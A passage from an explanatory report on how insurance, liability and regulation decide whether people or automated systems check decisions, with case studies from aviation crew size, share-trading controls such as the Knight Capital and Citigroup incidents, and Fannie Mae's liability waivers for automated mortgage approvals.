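| 50% | 0.6 times |

AIN did not know the share, so its data fit a large benefit from the second pilot, no benefit, or even some harm. Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* later drew the same conclusion in very similar words, so it provides little independent support. It adds that no statistics show whether the safety pilots some owners hire have prevented accidents. AOPA found a bigger difference in how severe the accidents were: 12% of two-pilot jet accidents were fatal, and single-pilot accidents were two and a half times as likely to be.

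Two accidents in AIN's study show why a discount might depend on the second person's training. In Britain, the lone pilot of a Citation 525 checked the forecast on a tablet while the jet climbed and lost speed. It stalled, rolled five times and damaged its wings before the pilot regained control. Another pilot watching the instruments would have had a good chance of noticing the falling speed.

The other accident killed the baseball player Thurman Munson in 1979 and was the first fatal crash of a jet under the new single-pilot rules. A flight instructor was sitting beside him but had never flown in a jet before that trip. The instructor saw that the plane was too low and said that the landing gear was still up. Munson lowered it at once, which made the plane sink faster. The warning was correct but did not address the main problem, that the plane was flying too slowly.

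Kingsley says underwriters are conservative because the data are mixed. In this case, they respond to the uncertainty by charging more for flying with fewer pilots. The discount may also reward more than having a second person watching, since two pilots who both train every year are probably more careful operators in general.

### The FAA withdraws its exemptions

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let qualified pilots fly some heavier Citation jets alone since 1984, even though the jets' certificates require two pilots. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency originally allowed this because no data specifically showed that safety would suffer, and because it would give operators flexibility, reduce their costs and provide data for future rules.

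Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the accident rate for Citation jets with one pilot was twice the rate with two. The FAA also found improper training and falsified records, and it refused or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of 14 training providers. Under the new policy, pilots of these jets need a copilot who is also qualified on the type, according to Haße (2026) in *FAA verlangt bei etlichen Citation-Modellen wieder zwei Piloten im Cockpit*.

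Poor training could account for some of the doubled accident rate, so the figure does not isolate the effect of flying without a second pilot. False records also cause problems for insurers, who rely on training documents to decide whom to cover and what to charge.

The FAA may still change its decision. Business aviation and Citation pilots' groups questioned it and asked to see the data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). In October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, acknowledged that the change had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*). *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) describes how single-pilot flying might be restored through more training and approved modifications to the aircraft.

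### The flight engineer

Automation has already removed one crew member from many airliners. Until the 1980s, many large jets carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressurization systems from a separate panel. Manufacturers then designed jets whose computers did much of this work and showed the pilots a message when something failed.

The main American pilots' union wanted to keep a third person in the cockpit. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force, led by the former FAA administrator John McLucas, to settle the dispute. The task force reported in July that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. The union had agreed to accept the result. Boeing had already begun building 767s with a flight engineer's station and converted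 most of them to the two-pilot layout. The Australian airline Ansett kept flight engineers on its 767s because of an agreement with their union.

The parties to this dispute were the union, the airlines, the manufacturers and the government. Insurers do not seem to have played a significant part. Airlines did not need a lower premium to want the change, since it saved them a salary on every flight.

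The engineer's removal is also a poor precedent for removing the second pilot. The new jets automated most of the engineer's routine tasks, and two pilots remained to check each other. Removing one of them would end that checking unless a machine could do it too.

### Flying with one pilot during the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed the next reduction in crew size. Under "extended minimum crew operations", both pilots would take off and land, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then need fewer. Under "single-pilot operations", only one pilot would be on board.

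EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results for the first. The researchers listed situations a crew might face, such as fire, engine failure or a sick passenger, and compared how two pilots and one pilot would handle each. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments in which one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and return.

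The researchers first considered what would happen if the lone pilot became ill or fell asleep. In a 1971 simulation of a pilot becoming subtly incapacitated, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. No existing instrument could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a person could. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might notice a problem too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

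Fatigue makes such an event more likely. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the resting pilot would not solve the problem immediately, because people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen stays alert enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time.

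The lone pilot would also have nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. In a simulated engine fire, crews who had just ended a single-pilot period did as well as other crews, but the test was easier because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

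The study concludes that operations with one pilot during cruise cannot currently be shown to be as safe as today's, which is a weaker claim than that they are more dangerous. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install. Still, the study expects those who want to remove a pilot to show that doing so is safe, whereas the FAA in 1984 accepted a lack of evidence of harm.

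The companion report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck finds even more problems with having only one pilot for the whole flight. It cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. Among charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The data may leave out pilots who collapsed and recovered on small charter flights, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The report notes that an aircraft would have to be able to fly itself to survive the loss of its only pilot.

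Insurance hardly figures in these proposals. Rutten and colleagues reviewed the costs of running an airline, including insurance, and expected most of them, apart from training, to stay the same. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers, argues that the real purpose is to get more work from each pilot and lower labor costs. These federations have jobs to protect, but the manufacturers' aim of using fewer pilots on long flights supports their account.

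Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA paused the work. Gilbert writes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that new cockpit technology must first be proven beneficial on flights with two pilots. Testing it this way would let regulators see how often it misses a problem while a second pilot is still there to deal with it.

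In 2026 EASA continued to prepare for more automation without dropping the two-pilot rule. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move toward specific requirements for AI systems on aircraft. In May the agency revised its guidance on how many people should be in the cockpit (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026), but the recommendations are not mandatory.

### Air France 447

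On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off, and the flight controls lost the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until its wings stalled. The other copilot told him to go back down but never took firm control. The speed readings returned within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but did not work out what was happening in time. The plane hit the Atlantic less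 than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

An advocate of fewer pilots can point out that the aircraft could still fly. If the crew had kept the nose and engine thrust roughly where they were, it would probably have continued safely until the readings returned. Software could be designed to hold them there. The second pilot did not save the flight, and neither did a third who returned to the cockpit.

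But the automation on board did not do that. It handed control to the pilots when its information was least reliable, and without them nobody could have taken over. Crews of other Airbus jets had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Those flights led to no large claims and attracted much less attention. An insurer judging whether pilots are worth having in such a failure would need to count those flights as well as the one that crashed.

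The warnings were also confusing. When the measured speed became very low, the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. The warning returned when the copilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to cause the alarm. Investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude, a skill pilots rarely practice when an autopilot does the work.

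The Air France 447 crash is directly relevant to the proposal for one pilot in the cruise. In the European experiments, crews found it hard to work together again after one pilot had been resting. On Air France 447, the captain had been away for only about ten minutes when he came back to two colleagues who could not explain the situation. Under the proposal, a pilot might wake from deep sleep and return to only one colleague, who might be equally unable to explain what was happening.

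A human can also cause the disaster. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing 150 people. The captain could not intervene from outside, but a second person in the cockpit might have been able to.

### Large losses that an insurer can see

An airliner crash is among the largest single losses that insurers regularly cover. If an aircraft is worth $150 million and carries 200 passengers, and compensation averages $2 million per passenger, the loss totals $550 million. A second pilot who costs $200 per flight hour would cover that cost by preventing one such loss every 2.75 million hours.

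American airlines flew very roughly 90 million hours in the 1980s, so the 51 cases in which one pilot took over from an incapacitated colleague work out to about one every 1.8 million hours. If even two thirds of those flights would otherwise have crashed, preventing those crashes would alone have justified the second pilot's pay. With today's better automation, a smaller share of such flights would crash without a second pilot.

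The calculation is very different for the surgeon's Citation, where a copilot would have cost about $850 per flight hour. If a crash cost $10 million, the copilot would have had to prevent one every 11,800 hours to cover the wages. AOPA puts the average for turboprops at 1.54 accidents per 100,000 hours, or one about every 65,000 hours. If the surgeon's jet was about as safe, even a copilot who prevented every accident would not have saved enough. An insurer can still offer a discount, because it does not pay the copilot, but the discount alone will rarely persuade an owner to hire one.

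The size of the possible loss also explains much of the legal requirement for a second pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that regulators accept one pilot in small aircraft partly because a crash kills fewer people, while a large airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many people.

Liability law gives airlines little reason to replace a pilot with software. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, an airline must compensate for a passenger's death up to a set amount, now about $200,000, whoever was at fault. Above that amount, it is liable unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. An airline that replaced a pilot with software would therefore still face claims first, unlike a clinic that lets the maker of a retinal screening system take responsibility for the system's diagnoses. The airline might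 recover money from the manufacturer later.

Airliner crashes are also well documented. Public investigators recover the flight data and cockpit recordings, reconstruct what each pilot did and publish their findings. Insurers can then consider whether another qualified person would have helped. Few insurers learn as much about a misdiagnosed patient or a robotaxi that delayed an ambulance.

It is plausible that insurers value the second pilot because losses are large, insured and visible. Premiums for small jets do not prove this, since a discount for training or professional crews would look much the same. Airline premiums cannot settle the question either, because every airline flight has two pilots, so there is no single-pilot group for comparison.

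If regulators allowed airlines to fly with one pilot, insurance premiums would take a long time to reflect the risk. To show with 95% confidence that these flights had fewer than one total loss per 2.75 million hours, airlines would need to fly about 8.2 million hours without a total loss. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take about ten years to fly that many hours.

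## Share trading: human approval removed for speed

A copilot has seconds or minutes to notice that a jet is losing speed, but someone approving share orders one at a time would have almost no time for each. Trading systems route orders in milliseconds or microseconds, and a single program can place more than 1,000 a second, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each order would need about 67 hours to check what such a program sends in two minutes.

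The Chicago Fed (2010) cites an estimate by the research firm TABB Group that algorithmic trading grew from 30% of American share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, concluded in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* that safeguards built around human judgment and speed needed rethinking.

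People still decide what to buy or sell, and they write and install the software that splits a large trade into thousands of small orders. They also set limits on those orders and watch for alerts, and they can disconnect a system that malfunctions. A trader may approve a sale worth billions of dollars without seeing any of the orders that carry it out.

### The market access rule

Investors who don't belong to an exchange place orders through a broker that does, and those orders carry the broker's identifier. By 2010, some brokers let hedge funds and other customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange ("naked" access). Bypassing the broker's systems could make trading faster, keep a customer's strategy secret and reduce fees.

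The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, even those it did not know about. Despite this liability, some brokers kept no check, automatic or human, on customers' trades and relied on the customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

In the SEC's example of the danger, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

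The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it that November. The rule requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

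The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that this rule requires brokers to use automated checks if any electronic system helps carry out a trade. A person may also review the order, but cannot replace the automated checks. Manual checks alone are enough only for a purely manual order, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades in person.

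The rule moves human judgment from individual orders to the setting of limits, where there is time for it. The SEC's staff expect a broker to use reasonable business judgment, to be able to explain why it chose a particular dollar amount, and to keep checking that the amount is still suitable. Only the broker providing access may change a customer's credit limit during the day.

### The Flash Crash

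On May 6, 2010, when the SEC had proposed the rule but not yet adopted it, American share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and soon recovered. The official report by the CFTC and the SEC, published that September, begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

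The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Human judgment was practical for a sale that size, but the program required no further judgment once it was running.

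At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the E-mini's price dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, told a Senate committee that sales of only 1,100 contracts had caused it. The exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders, and prices rallied afterwards. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to understand a market crash, so programs probably placed many of the new orders.

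A false alarm held traders up for only a few seconds, so the exchange could use its pause freely even if the software was often wrong. CME's markets had 77 automatic pauses of this kind in 2010, eight of them in equity products (CFTC, 2011).

The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of these kept falling. Many firms' own trading systems had also stopped when prices passed preset limits, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. So many stopped at once that few buyers were left. According to the official report, more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later canceled those trades.

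### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, and Knight updated the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones, if necessary, and sent them to the market. The new code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

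Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, starting on July 27. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the same instruction would start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system began emailing staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so nobody acted on them.

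When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started filling customers' orders and, without the counter, didn't stop. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped Knight's orders when the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

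Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to produce the same error as the eighth.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, at roughly 10:15. Its system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by more than 10%.

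If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the $2 million limit in about one second. If the losses also grew steadily, each minute that staff spent looking for the fault cost about $10 million. An automatic stop tied to the limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and so would a person who disconnected the system before looking for the fault. But disconnecting a firm that size also has a cost, and an employee without clear instructions might well hesitate.

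The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. If a second technician's time had cost $500, the check would have been worth paying for even if it prevented such a loss only once in 900,000 installations. The case for human review is very strong here because one decision about software controlled millions of orders and didn't have to be made in a millisecond.

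The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the August failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight's parent company merged with a competitor, GETCO, in July 2013.

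### Kill functions and staffing in Europe

European law sets out in more detail what people must be able to do. The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, defines algorithmic trading partly as trading with little or no human involvement in individual orders. Firms that trade this way must have suitable limits, test their systems and monitor them properly.

A supplementary regulation, 2017/589, requires a "kill function" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every market. Firms must also employ enough people with the skills to manage their trading systems, and compliance staff must be able to reach whoever controls the kill function. While a program is trading, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must both monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem.

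The regulation also requires automatic limits on each order's price, value and volume. A firm may send an order blocked by these limits only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. People therefore still review the few orders where they have time to consider whether the machine is wrong.

Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. They were in force when a trader at Citigroup's London business made one of the largest typing errors in stock market history.

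### Citigroup's mistaken order

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, explains what went wrong.

At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked the total in only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was not working, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

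Two minutes later, a pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the remaining total as about $196 billion.

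| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected part because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Trader canceled the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The trading program also slowed the sales, because it was designed to spread them over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, including parts of orders that the controls later suspended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

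The soft blocks gave the trader the final say over warnings that were correct, but the trader could dismiss hundreds of them with one click, so this was review in name only. A reviewer who had to type in the order's total value might have noticed the mistake.

#### The people who were supposed to be watching

Two teams should have caught the error. The one that normally monitored such trades was on scheduled leave and had passed its duties to a desk that mainly handled outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate any of them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why.

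The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader, who knew what the position should have been, found the mistake. At 9:07 a risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and growing, when the trader expected about plus $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader canceled the order at 9:10:30.

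A smaller loss in May 2018 had already shown how hard it is to fix orders in a hurry. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares through just in time. They noticed only after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The PRA notes that the alert screen did not link related orders or put the largest first.

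#### Where to set a limit

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. With that block, none of the mistaken order would have reached the market. Citigroup added a $4 billion block in London on May 13, 2022.

A limit that high would stop a $444 billion order but allow one 69 times as large as the trader intended. Lowering the limit would catch more mistakes but also block more genuine trades, which someone would then have to review. The break-even formula describes the same trade-off for a human reviewer.

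Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 incident. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, tells firms to make sure that limits return to their earlier values after temporary changes.

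### Insurance, capital and fines

Nothing in these cases indicates that an insurance premium or a capital charge led firms to stop approving individual orders. The order against Knight does not discuss insurance, but it does say that the loss caused "significant net capital problems". Net capital is the money a broker must keep available to meet its obligations. The requirement to hold it gave Knight a reason to avoid large trading losses, but no particular reason to choose either software or people to check orders.

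Ordinary liability insurance would not have covered most of the harm, because it pays claims by other people and Knight itself bore the main loss. Other investors had traded at distorted prices, but some gained while others lost, and few could easily have traced their gain or loss to Knight. A claims record would therefore show little of the harm, as with Waymo's stalled cars.

Speed and lower trading costs explain the change better. Computer programs already accounted for most American share trading before the market access rule existed. Regulators made firms set automatic limits and keep people who could change those limits or stop the trading, rather than restoring human approval of each order.

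Fines reinforced this, though unevenly. Knight's $12 million penalty was under 3% of its trading loss. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million (about $78 million at the time), well above what its mistaken order had cost. The regulators objected to missing and badly set limits, warnings that were too easy to dismiss, and monitors who did not respond.

An insurer that wanted to reward good controls could inspect some of these more easily than a reviewer's attention. It could check a hard limit, send a test order above it, and time how long staff took to cancel all orders. It would be harder to judge whether someone would use the kill function early enough, before they knew what was wrong.

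## Mortgage underwriting: lenders relieved of liability for automated approvals

American mortgage lenders get a written reduction in liability for automated approvals, unlike brokers, who got none for giving up human approval of share orders. If Fannie Mae's software approves a borrower and the lender then sells the loan to Fannie Mae, Fannie Mae gives up part of its right to make the lender buy the loan back.

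Congress created Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac to buy home loans from lenders, which can then lend the money again. The two companies package most of the loans into securities and guarantee the payments to investors, so they bear the loss if a borrower defaults.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot examine every loan before buying it, so they rely on the lender's promises, known as representations and warranties. The *Representation and Warranty Framework* from FHFA, which regulates both companies, defines these as the lender's assurance that a loan meets the buyer's standards, including those for documentation and underwriting. Underwriting means judging whether the borrower is likely to repay and whether the house is worth enough to secure the debt. If a loan turns out not to meet the standards, the company that bought it may require the lender to buy it back. By then the borrower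 may have stopped paying, in which case the lender bears the loss.

### How software took over the credit decision

Before 1990, loan officers compared each application with fixed limits, including limits on the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house) and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). In borderline cases, the underwriter had to decide whether, say, a strong credit history made up for high debt payments. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (2019) that defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn how to weigh one risk against another.

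Some lenders first programmed computers to imitate underwriters, which made decisions faster and more consistent but no more accurate. Freddie Mac instead used records of past loans to estimate how each fact about a borrower affected the chance of default. On one of its early worksheets, a loan passed if it had 15 or fewer risk points. In an example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower whose debt payments exceeded 50.5% of income got 30 points for the debt, lost 16 for an excellent credit score, and passed with 14. Another borrower with low debt payments but a weak credit score failed with 17.

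Freddie Mac released its Loan Prospector software in February 1995, and Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter (DU) that June. A lender enters data on the borrower's credit, the loan and the property, and receives an answer within minutes. An "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, while a "caution" meant that a person had to underwrite it. According to Freddie Mac (2002), the software evaluated 38,248 loans in 1995 and 7.38 million in 2001, and "manually underwriting every loan" had become "a distant memory". *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, revised May 2026) reports that lenders used one of the two companies' systems for about two thirds of new American mortgages in 2023.

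Lenders had strong reasons to automate besides liability. *Automated Underwriting*, a 2003 draft paper by Freddie Mac employees Gates, Waldron and Zorn, reports that approved loans took two months to close on average during the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993. It also cites a Fannie Mae estimate that automation saved up to $1,500 per loan. *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997) describes Fannie Mae's goal of cutting processing from eight weeks to five days, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that early adopters shortened processing by only about four days.

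The savings were not obvious at first. An earlier version of Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (2025) puts the cost of a Loan Prospector approval at about $400 in November 1995. Lenders adopted the systems much faster after 1997, when another refinancing boom would otherwise have forced them to hire many more underwriters.

### The promises that lenders no longer make

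If the final answer from Desktop Underwriter (DU) is "Approve/Eligible", Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026) now excuses the lender from promising that the borrower is creditworthy or that the loan is eligible for sale to Fannie Mae. The waiver applies only if the data is complete, accurate and free of fraud, and the lender meets DU's conditions and documents that it has done so. It does not cover the value or condition of the property.

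A lender gets no such waiver if DU returns "Refer with Caution". The same applies if DU finds a loan out of scope, "even if the underwriter believes that the mortgage should be approved".

The basic waiver was in force by January 2015, the date of Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), which explains how a lender can lose it. Much of the later relief followed from the mortgage crisis. When house prices fell, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac demanded that lenders buy back more loans. Foote and colleagues report that lenders then followed the companies' rules more carefully, which probably lengthened processing times. In this case, the added liability seems to have made lenders check more.

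The companies had wide discretion over what counted as a defect, and the FHFA found that this uncertainty could lead lenders to add stricter rules of their own. The agency began reforming the system with both companies in 2012. Freddie Mac's *Selling Representation and Warranty Framework* releases lenders from some of their promises about an eligible loan once the borrower has an acceptable payment history or the loan has passed a quality review.

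In October 2016, Fannie Mae (2016) launched Day 1 Certainty, which relieves lenders of some liability as soon as Fannie Mae buys the loan. The table shows the main forms of relief it has granted.

| What the lender no longer has to answer for | Main condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's creditworthiness and the loan's eligibility | DU approves the loan on accurate data | By January 2015 |
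| Income calculation and the data in the income report | DU validates the income | October 2016 |
| Borrower's assets and employment | DU validates them | December 2016 |
| Property value | The appraisal gets a good enough risk score from Fannie Mae's software | December 2016 |
| Debts the borrower hid, other than mortgages | DU approves the loan and grants this relief | In force in April 2026 |

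When Fannie Mae (2016) introduced the property-value relief, it required DU's approval as well as a qualifying appraisal score. By 2018 the relief no longer depended on how the lender had underwritten the loan, according to Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2018). The property had to be a single home. A person still appraised it, and software had to give the appraisal a risk score of 2.5 or lower.

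For some loans, Freddie Mac's software offers an appraisal waiver. A lender that accepts it can skip the human appraisal and is no longer responsible for the house's value, condition or marketability.

Self-employed borrowers' income is hard to calculate, and Fannie Mae directly penalizes lenders for overriding some automated calculations of it. If a lender uses an approved outside company's tool, Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for the accuracy of the calculation, but the lender must enter the tool's exact figure in DU without manually overriding it. The lender therefore loses the protection even if an underwriter lowers the figure out of caution. The rule for Fannie Mae's own Income Calculator is more sensible, because the lender may use less income than the tool calculates, but not more.

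After an automated approval, the lender's staff must still review the whole file for information that DU did not receive or that contradicts what it did receive. The underwriter's main job changes from judging the borrower to checking the data. When DU validates the data, the lender has less reason to check it, but it must still investigate any contradiction in the file and loses its relief from liability if investigating would have changed the data.

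### One loan by two routes

Suppose a borrower takes out a $270,000 loan on a $300,000 house and defaults after two years, still owing $264,000. The house brings in $200,000 after costs, so somebody loses $64,000. To keep the example simple, assume that Fannie Mae demands repurchase whenever a promise was false and the lender has no relief.

| What Fannie Mae finds | Underwriter approved the loan manually | DU approved the loan |
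|---|---|---|
| The borrower did not meet its credit standards, but all data were accurate | Lender loses $64,000 | Fannie Mae loses $64,000 |
| The income was false, and DU had not validated it | Lender loses $64,000 | Lender loses $64,000 |
| The income report was false, but DU had validated it | Does not apply | Fannie Mae loses $64,000 |
| The appraisal was too high, and the lender had no relief for it | Lender loses $64,000 | Lender loses $64,000 |
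| All promises were true, and the borrower lost a job | Fannie Mae loses $64,000 | Fannie Mae loses $64,000 |

The first row shows what a lender gains directly from an automated credit decision. In practice, the lender might pay less than the full loss, because Fannie Mae has listed alternatives to repurchase since 2015 (Fannie Mae, 2015).

Before making the loan, the lender has to consider how likely such a loss is. The rates used here are invented for illustration. If 2% of loans default and Fannie Mae finds an error of judgment in a tenth of those, the waiver is worth 0.02 × 0.10 × $64,000, or $128 per loan. That is far below the $1,500 that automation was supposed to save in other costs. If 10% of loans default in a crisis, with an average loss of $110,000, and Fannie Mae finds such errors in 30% of them, the waiver is worth $3,300 per loan. A lender might therefore care much more about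 the waiver after a crash than in good years.

The waiver penalizes only some overrides. A lender takes on extra liability when its underwriter approves a loan that DU flagged, much as a radiologist takes a legal risk by dismissing an AI's warning. It can refuse a borrower whom DU approved without breaking any promise to Fannie Mae, but it then gives up the income from a loan whose risk Fannie Mae would mostly have borne. An underwriter with a vague doubt and no evidence of false data therefore has little reason to refuse.

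### Freddie Mac's comparison of underwriters and software

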